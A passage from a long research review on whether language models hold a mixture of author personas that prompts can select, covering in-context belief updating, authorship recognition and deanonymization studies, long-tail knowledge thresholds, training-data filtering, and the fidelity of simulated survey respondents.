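Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 for the ten models reported in detail, and larger models generally did better. But the actual shift was typically 30 to 48 percent as large as it should have been. If the same shortfall applied to the one-in-a-million author, reaching 99 percent would take between 380 and 620 tokens instead of 184. Because the shortfall multiplies the number of tokens by a constant, that number would still grow logarithmically with the author's rarity.

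The closest test of the formula on personas is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They chose five personas that models rarely adopt unprompted: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and somebody who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would say a certain thing, each with the answer that fitted the persona. The researchers then asked a new question and recorded the probability of the fitting answer. They modelled it as

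$$\text{log-odds}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where b is the log-odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ and α are constants fitted to each persona. On settings they had held back from the fitting, predictions and behaviour correlated at 0.98. The personas took over suddenly, as the log-odds form implies, and the formula also predicted roughly when. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, a technique called activation steering, worked like a change in b. In effect, it gave the persona a different mixture weight.

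The exponent means that later examples count for less than earlier ones, which makes rarity somewhat more expensive. Take α = 0.5 as an illustration. An author with a millionth of the text starts twice as far behind as one with a thousandth, and needs four times as many examples to reach even odds, instead of twice as many. That is worse than the simple calculation suggests, but it is a small penalty for having written a thousand times less. Larger models may also need less prompting. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters adopted the personas after a few examples, while the 8-billion version often needed more. (These models had all been through post-training, which discourages such personas, so b reflects more than the corpus.)

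Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that it is not. They showed models 50 flips of a biased coin and had them continue the sequence. A Bayesian forecaster learns nothing about the coin from flips it generates itself, so its forecast shouldn't change on average as it adds more. Most models passed this test when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent with 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

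This is good evidence that the rule doesn't hold exactly, but the reply requires only that evidence in the prompt shift the weights in the right direction and by a reasonable fraction of the right amount. The drift over long outputs may be a bigger problem. If personas drift in a similar way, a voice the prompt picked out correctly could change as the model's own text accumulates. This is speculation, because Falck and colleagues tested only simple synthetic data.

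### Recognising an author from a page of text

A model can shift its weights towards the right author only if it can infer something about who is writing. Several studies have tested this by asking models about a text's writer. In an informal experiment in 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5 essays from the dating site OKCupid, averaging 300 words, and it identified the writers' gender correctly 86 percent of the time. It also did better than guessing from population frequencies on education and ethnicity, but not on age or sexuality. To check that the model hadn't memorized the profiles, the researchers also gave it student essays too recent to be in its training data, and it still got gender right 80 percent of the time.

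More recent models can often name the person who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. For comments by very active Reddit users, it gave the right username 69 percent of the time. When its stated confidence was 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time.

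Even before considering style, knowing that a text is a conference review limits its possible authors to some thousands of people, so the model didn't have to pick each reviewer out of everyone who has ever written. Even so, one text often contained enough evidence to identify one person.

In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, named the writer of 92 percent of stories by authors it rated highly familiar, 20 percent of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by authors unknown to it. The log-odds formula can't easily explain such a steep fall, because it implies that identifying a rarer author should take only somewhat more text. More likely, the model never learned the unknown authors as individuals, which violates the first assumption. A middle group consists of authors the model learned but doesn't readily recall. More reasoning effort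 raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8 to 38 percent on Reddit users it rated a little familiar, but only from 88 to 89 percent on those it rated very familiar.

A model that can't name a writer can still notice what sort of person is writing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes inferring authors' traits from text as well established. It also cites a 2025 audit by Wyss and Overdorf, who removed the true author of a social media text from the list of candidates. The wrong guesses then tended to be people demographically similar to the real author. If a persona mixture behaves the same way, someone missing from it would get the voice of a similar person who wrote more.

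(With tools, models no longer need to have learned the author. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave a model full internet access and had it re-identify pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News, with results that would take a human investigator hours. That is bad news for anonymous posters, but it says little about what the model could write unaided.)

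### A label, a life story or a sample of writing

The simplest way to ask for a perspective is to name a demographic group, as in "answer as a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio". Such a label carries little information. If it specifies one of two sexes, four age bands, four regions, two parties and four levels of education, there are 256 possible combinations, so it supplies at most 5.5 of the 18.4 nats needed for the one-in-a-million author. With roughly 260 million adults in the United States, each combination covers about a million people on average.

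Under the mixture equation, the model fills in the remaining traits by drawing from authors who fit the label. Suppose 60 percent of them, weighted by how much they wrote, are religious. One run may then produce a religious woman and the next an atheist, each consistent from start to finish. Two runs agree on religion only 52 percent of the time. With ten independent traits split the same way, two runs agree on all ten about once in 700 tries. The chatbot's object in the game of 20 questions could change between runs for the same reason.

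The weighting is also a problem for the reply, because a few authors write much of the text within each group too. Someone who asks for a retired nurse gets the retired nurses in the corpus in proportion to their output, so a nurse with a blog counts for far more than one who wrote nothing. A label may even select the wrong writers. Few people describe themselves as "a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio", but journalists often describe others that way, so the phrase is partly evidence that someone else is writing about such a woman.

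A long life story narrows down the possible authors further. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had base models write about 10,000 such stories in response to the request "Tell me about yourself". A story may not mention traits such as the narrator's education, so the researchers asked each persona demographic questions several times and recorded how often each answer came up. They treated unstated traits as probabilities because a persona, unlike a person, has no fixed answer.

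Next they matched narrators to real respondents from three Pew surveys. They scored each pair by multiplying the probabilities that the narrator had each of the respondent's traits. In the version called greedy matching, each respondent got the highest-scoring narrator, and several respondents could share one. The prompt consisted of the story, the respondent's demographic details and six to eight survey questions. For comparison, the researchers used two kinds of label prompt: a short factual biography and a list of questions and answers about the same traits.

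The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the real ones, averaged over questions. This distance measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two distributions match, so lower is better. For labels, the table shows the result from whichever of the two prompts did better on that survey.

| | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
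|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, label | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, label | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the real sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, life stories beat the better label by 3 to 10 percent. With Mixtral, they did better on one survey and worse on two. Both methods stayed several times further from the real respondents than two random halves of those respondents were from each other. The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 18 percent in matching answers and 27 percent in consistency, but in the results section these figures are the advantage of matched stories over randomly assigned ones. So whether the story suits the respondent matters more than whether the prompt uses a story or a label.

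That is roughly what one should expect. The model made up the stories, so they contain no new information about any real respondent. Each story fixes one draw from the mixture, so that the same narrator answers every question. Because the model wrote the stories with its own mixture weights, common kinds of narrator are over-represented among them. Moon and colleagues corrected for this through the matching, which used survey data from outside the model.

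Minwoo Kang, one of Anthology's creators, extended the method in a dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026). A base model produces longer stories by answering a series of interview questions, and a post-trained model removes inconsistent answers. Personas built from these stories reproduced several patterns found in American partisans, including exaggerated ideas of what the other side thinks of them and favouritism towards their own party in games about sharing money. Kang concludes that the stories must be deep and consistent to reproduce these patterns.

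Labels and invented stories contain nothing the person wrote. A sample of someone's own words should do better per token, because every token adds evidence to the formula's sum, including evidence about traits nobody would think to list. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that even a short text can contain a lot of this evidence. But recognising an author is a different task from predicting the author's opinions on a new subject, and Moon and colleagues didn't include people's own writing among their prompts.

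One anecdote offers mixed evidence. A user of GPT-4's base version pasted in a personal essay, formatted as a blog post, and asked the model to continue the blog. One continuation was a second post listing ideas its author endorsed. Several were unusual beliefs that the user held but didn't think the essay had hinted at. However, the list also included beliefs the user didn't hold, and none of the continuations reflected the user's main interest at the time, AI.

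## Which authors are learned well enough to be simulated

A page of text can pick out a one-in-a-million author only if the model learned that author in training. An ideal model would have learned every author, but real models have a fixed number of parameters and can't match their data exactly, so they may learn some authors only roughly and others not individually at all.

### The gain from learning one more author

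Suppose a model already predicts author a tolerably well as a generic writer on a's subjects, and that learning a individually would lower the loss on a's text by a further δ_a nats per token. Since a wrote n_a of the corpus's T tokens, the average loss over the whole corpus falls by

$$\Delta L=\frac{n_a}{T}\,\delta_a$$

which is the author's share of the text times the improvement per token. A writer with an odd style or odd opinions has a large δ and can be worth learning from relatively little text. Someone who writes much like everyone else has a small δ, but the generic prediction already fits that person, so leaving them out does little harm. The authors most at risk are unusual people who wrote little.

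In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, five times the size of Dolma, an author who wrote one token in every 100 million would have written 150,000 tokens. That is a longish novel, or three years of posts by one of Pew's heavy tweeters, and a good parodist could learn a lot about the author's style from it. But if learning the author reduces the loss on the author's own tokens by 0.1 nats each, the illustrative figure from the log-odds calculation, the average loss over the corpus falls by only a billionth of a nat, or one part in two billion if that loss is perhaps 2 nats per token.

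*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that language models store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a trillion parameters has room for 2 trillion bits. If every author got space in proportion to their text, this author would get 20,000 bits, which is about the size of 400 words of plain text and enough for a decent summary of somebody's opinions. But a model that minimises its loss under a size limit uses its capacity wherever that lowers the loss most, rather than in proportion to text, and leaves out first the information that lowers the loss least per bit.

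### Thresholds for rare material

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. In one experiment, they trained models with 410 million parameters on data in which 1.28 million biographies made up 10 to 40 percent of the mix. The models could complete almost none of the facts when the biographies' share was 30 percent or less, but got 80 percent right when it was 40 percent.

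Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20 percent, a smaller model still knew almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

These shares are enormous next to one in 100 million, but what matters is how often each separate fact appears. Gu and colleagues derive a threshold frequency below which a fact isn't worth its space, and it falls as the model's size M grows:

$$f_{\text{thres}}\propto\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

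Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models get larger. The measured exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

When the researchers discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, the 410-million-parameter models' accuracy rose from almost zero to 37 percent. If models learn authors the way they learn biographies, a group can supply a lot of text without the model learning any member individually, because the text is spread over too many people.

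In the invented example, each of the ten prolific authors wrote 8 percent of the text, and each of the ninety ordinary ones wrote 0.2 percent. Suppose the threshold lies between these figures. In the extreme case, the mixture then has eleven components instead of a hundred: ten individual authors and one composite of the other ninety. The composite would be an average, which the persona-mixture view says a model avoids.

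Models trained on real text show the same dependence on frequency. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted, for each of a set of trivia questions, the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about ten thousand. People did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so those questions weren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents, and removing them greatly reduced its accuracy on questions that originally had many.

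The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes models' poor learning of rare facts partly to the training procedure. A rare fact causes only occasional, noisy adjustments to a model's parameters, while common patterns cause steady ones.

Newer models know far more rare facts, apparently because they are larger. Li tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions graded by obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did no measurably better than older ones of the same size.

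### From facts to voices

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts, although Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for one simple skill, calculating the slope of a line. The evidence applies to perspectives only by analogy, and the analogy probably makes perspectives seem harder to learn than they are. A model has to store the fact that a certain student hacking contest began in 2014, because nobody can work out the date from general knowledge. But a person's opinions are partly predictable from one another. Li distinguishes facts like the contest's date from skills such as reasoning, which better training does fit into fewer parameters. A perspective presumably contains both facts and skills.

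Authorship recognition is the closest thing to a direct test. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 69 percent of Reddit comments by very active users, but only 31 percent of comments overall. It recognised 26 percent of the 860 users at least once. Opus 5.5 recognised none of the accounts that had never posted in the same forum before. Desai and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data, as the share-times-gain argument would predict.

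Fame isn't required, though. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), a blogger who claims to be one of the most minor personalities on the internet reports that Claude could reliably name the blogger from a piece of writing. (Even a minor blogger has published far more than most people ever will.)

Testing whether a model recognizes an author can overestimate or underestimate how well it can simulate them. The model might identify a programmer by a favorite topic but have learned nothing else about that person, or it might be able to write in someone's voice without connecting the voice to a name.

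*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) notes that various studies found models "either not encoding or not generating less frequent" perspectives. The persona-mixture reply can still hold if a model encodes a perspective but rarely generates it, since a better prompt might draw it out. The reply would fail for any perspective the model doesn't encode. A sample of the model's unprompted answers looks the same in both cases.

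### Voices made from common parts

A defender of the reply can answer that a model doesn't need to learn rare authors one at a time. The corpus may contain only one libertarian Quaker beekeeper, but libertarians, Quakers and beekeepers have each written plenty. If a model has learned thirty independent yes-or-no traits from common authors, it can combine them to describe about a billion possible people, and specifying one of them takes thirty bits instead of thousands. This is the "gears" argument again, with the rare author as a new combination of traits the model needed to learn anyway.

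Some evidence suggests that a model can pick up a whole outlook from a small sample. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set came from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable. They then used a questionnaire to test parts of the outlook that the training had left out, including ways of coping, what a person remembers, and how they explain events.

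Before training, the models chose the reply that matched a given belief 17 percent of the time, which is chance with six options. Afterwards, they chose the reply that matched the trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't reproduce the shift. The belief also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable were three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to respond "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer.

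The models seem to have contained much of this outlook already. Wu and colleagues reproduced part of the shift by adding a single fixed direction to the internal activity of a model that had not had the extra training. So a few hundred sentences may have been enough to select an outlook formed from many other people's writing.

Models may likewise need little text to pick up a style. The method in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) relies on a model's ability to pick up a style from a single example. It scores how well the model predicts a styled text from a neutral version of that text. With large enough models, the method matched or beat purpose-built systems in most settings.

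However, Wu and colleagues studied additional training, when the model had already read its corpus, and feeling incapable is among the most written-about experiences. Their results therefore provide little evidence about outlooks that hardly anybody has described. The results for one of the six beliefs also suggest what can go wrong. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt unlovable moved 9.5 points towards "unlovable" and 13.7 points towards "worthless". The error is understandable, since the clinicians who checked the questionnaire also tended to confuse the two, but the models still ended up closer to someone with a similar belief than to the person they had trained on.

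The argument should fail where a belief or experience has no common counterpart. Knowing how strict rural Christians write would help a model imitate a member of a small sect, but it wouldn't reveal the sect's private doctrine about, for example, which days are safe for travel. The model could learn that only if it had been written down often enough. The same goes for what a rare illness feels like, or for the obligations between cousins in a society that outsiders have barely described.

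If features shared with other people provide 95 percent of the possible improvement for the author with 150,000 tokens, the remaining 5 percent, which is peculiar to this author, amounts to one twentieth of a billionth of a nat. A model with too little capacity for both would keep the shared features, which also help it predict other people's text, and drop the peculiar ones. It would then fluently imitate the nearest ordinary type of person, and a reader who didn't know the author would have no way to notice.

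### Who gets into the corpus

An author's share of the text depends partly on developers' choices, as it did for the poets in the Tamil model's corpus. If author a wrote w_a words, developers keep a fraction k_a of them, and the model sees each kept word r_a times on average, then

$$\frac{n_a}{T}=\frac{w_a k_a r_a}{\sum_b w_b k_b r_b}$$

Quality filters change k. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then favoured pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was modest by itself. A one-point rise in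 a newspaper's average score corresponded to a doubling of local home values, or to a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees.

The students' topics affected their scores far more than where they lived. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points, which is a difficulty for the persona-mixture reply because people usually describe their own lives in the first person. The filter scored reliable and unreliable news sites about the same, so accuracy did not raise a site's score.

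The reference texts also had prolific authors. Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common authors in Books3, a large collection of e-books, were British and American and often wrote romance, mysteries or children's books. Their paper mentions L. Ron Hubbard and Danielle Steel. People worried about the values of prolific authors might start with these writers rather than with Twitter. In OpenWebText, a copy of the Reddit-approved pages, 1 percent of web domains supplied 75 percent of the documents, and the biggest were news organisations such as the BBC and the Guardian.

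Newer corpora use different filters. FineWeb-Edu, which supplied the web text for most of Gu and colleagues' experiments, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. Nobody seems to have repeated the school-newspaper test on it, but a filter that selects teaching material probably doesn't favour diaries.

Developers also choose which sites to train on. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79 percent of comments in a Reddit forum about the programming language C++, but only 13 percent in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have used more text from programming forums because it makes models better at coding. If so, C++ programmers are easier to simulate than anthropologists partly for commercial reasons.

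Another kind of filter drops any document that contains certain offensive words. According to research that Gururangan and colleagues cite, this removes a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar problem in social media moderation, where hate speech detectors suppress posts by drag queens and by speakers of African American English.

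Deduplication changes r by removing exact copies. A news-agency report that appears on 500 websites counts 500 times before deduplication and once afterwards, while a novelist's hundred different books all remain. Deduplication therefore reduces the weight of authors whom others copy, but not of authors who simply write a lot. It could also hurt a little-known writer whose one good essay had spread across the web, because the essay might have passed the threshold only with those copies.

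Collecting more text of the same kind won't help models learn rare authors much, because what is rare in one large collection tends to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared how much five corpora contained about each of their trivia questions, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97.

### People whom others write about

A person who never wrote anything has a mixture weight of zero, so their log-odds start at minus infinity and no prompt, however long, can raise them. Most people have a weight close to zero. At two tweets a month, the median user in Pew's first study would need about two centuries to produce 150,000 tokens.

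A model can still predict people who write little or nothing if they resemble people who do write. This may work reasonably well on many political questions, since Pew found only small differences between heavy and light users. It will work badly for groups in which hardly anyone writes, such as small children, people with advanced dementia, adults who can't read, and speakers of languages with little written text. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that ways of speaking missing from the training data can disappear from models' output, and that the gaps may become permanent as developers train new models on the output of old ones.

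Many of these groups appear in the corpus because parents, doctors, journalists and anthropologists write about them. A prompt that mentions a toddler therefore mostly raises the weight of parents as authors. The model has learned how other people describe toddlers, and experiments have found that some prompted voices sound more like an outsider's description of a group than like the group itself.

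The amount of text about a person may not match the amount that person has written, even for professional writers. Li tested whether 140 models recognised 345 computer scientists. The scientists' citation counts and a related measure of influence together explained only about 35 percent of the variation in recognition. Researchers with their own Wikipedia page or a very popular piece of software had much higher recognition rates, at least 86 percent, however rarely others had cited them. Li suspects that models memorise the tutorials, blog posts and course notes around a piece of research more than the research itself, although the study didn't measure those materials directly. The active Reddit users, by contrast, have written a great deal, but almost nobody has written about them.

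### Few people or little text

A minority of the population can write most of the text. One way to measure this imbalance is to divide a group's share of the text by its share of the population. Among the American Twitter users in Pew's 2018 data, this ratio is 8 for the most active tenth and about 0.2 for the other 90 percent.

Some minorities have a ratio of actual to expected authorship well above 1. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (Precel, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of the Pile, a widely used open corpus, Jewish Americans had written. The researchers counted authors with any of 35 distinctively Jewish surnames in five parts of the corpus: medical papers, books, scientific preprints, computer code and American court opinions. Earlier demographic research had found that about a tenth of American Jews have one of these names, so the researchers could scale up the counts.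 They estimated that Jewish Americans wrote 7 to 10 percent of the books, although they are about 2 percent of the American population. Across the five parts, the ratio ranged from about 2 to 6.5.

These figures are rough. They rest on the assumption that Jews with the 35 surnames publish as much as other Jews do, and they leave out the Pile's web pages, which rarely identify their authors. They also count each author of a document once, however long the document is. Precel and colleagues think education is part of the explanation and expect similar results for Asian Americans and Hindu Americans. Their concern is economic: the people whose work trained the models may be the first to lose jobs to them.

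For the persona-mixture reply, the finding means that a group's small size doesn't by itself make it hard to simulate. A few million people who publish a lot give a model far more to learn from than a much larger group who publish little.

But knowing who wrote a text doesn't tell you much about whose perspective it expresses. You usually can't learn anything about an author's religion or family life from a court opinion, a medical paper or a computer program. So even if the five sources contain several times the expected amount of writing by Jewish Americans, a model could still learn rather little from them about how Jewish Americans see the world.

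## Whether prompted voices match the people they stand for

Even a model that has learned a lot about a group may not speak for it accurately. If asked for the opinion of a blind man, a Quaker or a retired nurse, the model will nearly always supply one, so almost every perspective is reachable in the weakest sense. Fidelity is a stricter standard that measures how closely a prompted voice matches the real people it stands for, including their disagreements with each other.

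### Three tests of fidelity

Imagine a church whose 100 members rate two proposals from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). One would let women preach and the other would replace the communion wine with grape juice. Fifty traditionalists give both proposals a 1, and fifty reformers give both a 5. A simulation of these members could be right in three ways:

1. The right average. The real average on each question is 3, so a hundred simulated members who all answer 3 pass this test, although no real member gave that answer.
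2. The right spread. The simulated answers have to divide among the options as the real ones do, with fifty 1s and fifty 5s on each question.
3. The right links. Answers that go together in a real person have to go together in a simulated one. If the model draws each answer separately, about a quarter of the simulated members will want women preachers and wine, and another quarter will want neither. No real member holds either combination.

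In symbols, let X₁ to X_k be one person's answers to k questions, and let g be the group. The tests compare

$$E[X_j\mid g],\qquad P(X_j\mid g),\qquad P(X_1,\dots,X_k\mid g)$$

between the simulation and the real group. The last expression determines the other two, so a simulation that fully passes the third test passes all of them. The reverse doesn't hold, as the church shows.

A perfect persona mixture, sampled at temperature 1, would pass all three tests when compared with the text in its corpus. It could still fail them when compared with the church's members, because the reformers might write a newsletter while the traditionalists write nothing.

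### GPT-3 as a stand-in for survey respondents

The best early evidence for the persona-mixture reply came from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American surveys and had it answer as each one. OpenAI had released GPT-3 as a base model, so this was close to a direct test of the mixture. Its answers were biased for or against a group depending on whom the prompt described, and these biases followed those of the real respondents. Argyle and colleagues concluded that the model contains many biases rather than one.

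In one of their studies, GPT-3 listed words that a given partisan might use to describe Democrats and Republicans. Readers thought a person had written its lists a little over 60 percent of the time, about as often as they did for lists people had actually written. Other studies compared the model's votes, and the links between its answers, with those in a national election survey. The results were encouraging on all three tests, at least for American politics, which Americans have written about extensively.

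Later results, several of them collected in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), are more mixed. In simulations of the European Social Survey, naming the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Even then, the simulation captured only about a quarter of the variation between countries, and results varied a lot between questions. A consumer-research method did better. It asks a model for a free-text reaction to a product and converts the reaction to a rating. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, it reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90 percent as reliably as the same people would have on a second try. The paper also cites a review of 25 studies that found good matches for some outcomes and distorted portrayals of groups for others.

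*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a quick and a slow way of simulating respondents with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It examines both the answers and the relations between them. The quick way did at least as well as the slow one, but both still differed meaningfully from the human samples.

Comparisons like these also depend on many small decisions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) examines four: which model to use, what temperature to set, how much demographic detail to include, and how to sample answers on a rating scale. One of its targets is Argyle and colleagues' study of the links between answers.

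### Insiders' accounts and outsiders' imitations

A simulation can go wrong because the prompt picks out people who write about a group rather than members of that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then prompted four post-trained models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna) with each identity and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

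One question was what it is like to have a certain identity in American society today. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political topics such as immigration, the problem largely disappeared for White people but persisted for the other two groups, and it also affected women and Generation Z. GPT-4, answering about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which few blind people seem likely to start with.

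Wang and colleagues think that the labels pick out the wrong authors because writers seldom mention their own race or eyesight. This would also explain the odd position of White people, who aren't a small group but rarely mention being White. If the explanation is right, base models should make the same mistake, but the study didn't include any.

When the researchers replaced the label "Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers often moved closer to those of actual Black men, though not all the way. Text more often carries its author's name than the author's race.

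Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tried nine kinds of prompt on five post-trained models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They combined three ways of giving the model a role with three ways of conveying race and gender. For example, they told the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asked it to think of such a woman in the third person, or had it continue an interview in which she had just stated her gender and ethnicity. They conveyed race and gender with a plain description, a list of categories, or a surname and title.

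The interview format and the names produced fewer stereotyped self-descriptions in all five models. With the other prompts, Black personas tended to bring up resilience and strength, Middle Eastern ones brought up faith, and some models answered English prompts in another language when playing Hispanic people. Interviews probably work better because the person speaks for themselves, so the prompt resembles text by an insider. Names can mislead models, which took some surnames common among Black Americans to be French and described one Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

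On 100 Pew survey questions, the prompt's wording mattered less. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance from real opinions was 0.12 with an interview prompt that stated the demographics explicitly and 0.14 with most other prompts. For random answers, it was 0.25. The model matched Black respondents best and White respondents worst, so on this measure too, being in a minority didn't by itself make a group harder to simulate.

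### Too little disagreement within a group

The five models in this study differed greatly in how well they reproduced the spread of opinion. Llama-3.3-70B usually identified a group's most common answer, but in 88 percent of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999, which left almost no room for minority views. Real groups are almost never that united, so the model's answers were further from the survey results than random answers were. The same was true of Gemma-3-27B.

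Wang and colleagues found such flattening in their chat models too, and higher temperatures reduced it but didn't remove it. They attribute it to the training loss, which they say rewards likelier text and so discourages a range of answers. This explanation is wrong as stated, because dropping a view held in 30 percent of the relevant text would raise the loss. The cause must be something else, such as limited capacity, decoding or post-training.

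In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) distinguished how well a model can estimate the spread of a group's answers from how well its own answers reproduce that spread. They told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads, then asked for a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" were often far from the stated odds. The results were much more accurate when the researchers asked for thirty flips in a row or for the probability itself.

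They then did the same with opinions. The questions came from American and international surveys and from a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. The models had to represent groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a certain country. In one condition the models stated what percentage of the group would give each answer, and in another they produced thirty sample answers in a row. The scores below give the share of answers that would have to change to match the real group, so lower is better.

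| | Stated percentages | Thirty sample answers | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 | | |

Every model described groups better than it imitated them. Part of the extra error in imitation is sampling noise, since even thirty draws from the real distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. If this noise is independent of a model's other errors, the two combine to about 0.25 for Opus, well below its actual error of 0.325. For GPT-3.5, though, noise could account for the whole difference.

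The model's direct probabilities for each answer did worst. GPT-4 scored 0.550, much worse than giving every option an equal share. Someone who asks a model one multiple-choice question gets an answer drawn from those probabilities, so the ordinary way of using a model revealed the least of the information it had learned.

Stated percentages aren't especially accurate either. Meister and colleagues had people guess the same distributions for the American survey and the book questions, and they scored 0.250, worse than GPT-4's 0.204. But people are notoriously bad at guessing what their political opponents think, so outperforming them doesn't show that GPT-4 is accurate. Prompted with only the party label, the models also gave a simulated Democrat a 25 percent chance of being very likely to read a given book, about twice the real figure of 12 percent. Showing the models the group's real answers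 to five similar questions reduced the gap significantly. All five models were assistants, so the study doesn't establish that base models sample badly.

### What makes simulated opinions more varied

A practical question is how to get more disagreement from a model that produces too little. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) gave seven chat models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok, 100 open questions from real users on subjects such as religion, gender and AI ethics. The models answered each question as 20 invented people, described in the prompts at four levels of detail. The shortest descriptions gave only an occupation, such as elementary school teacher. The next added a name, age, race, gender and location. The third added education, income, marital status, religion and politics, and the longest was a biography of about 150 words. For comparison, the models also answered without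 a persona.

Another model extracted the separate opinions from every answer, and Yao measured how far apart they were in meaning. Full biographies raised this distance by about 14 percent compared with using no persona. On most models, the occupation alone produced most of the gain. Adding the name and demographic details reduced variety in three of the seven models, and then adding education, income, religion and politics had almost no effect.

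It seems strange that telling a model someone's religion barely affects the range of opinions on questions that include religion. Yao suggests that a job calls up a wide range of associations, while demographic details call up stereotypes. In terms of the mixture, "teacher" fits many kinds of author, and each further label rules some of them out. But these explanations are after the fact. In a small test, human judges somewhat more often found the occupation-only answers broader, but the result wasn't conclusive.

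Two other quick fixes, telling the model to consider diverse perspectives and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1, had negligible effects. If the models' probabilities had contained a wide range of views, temperature should have mattered more, so much of the narrowness was probably there before decoding.

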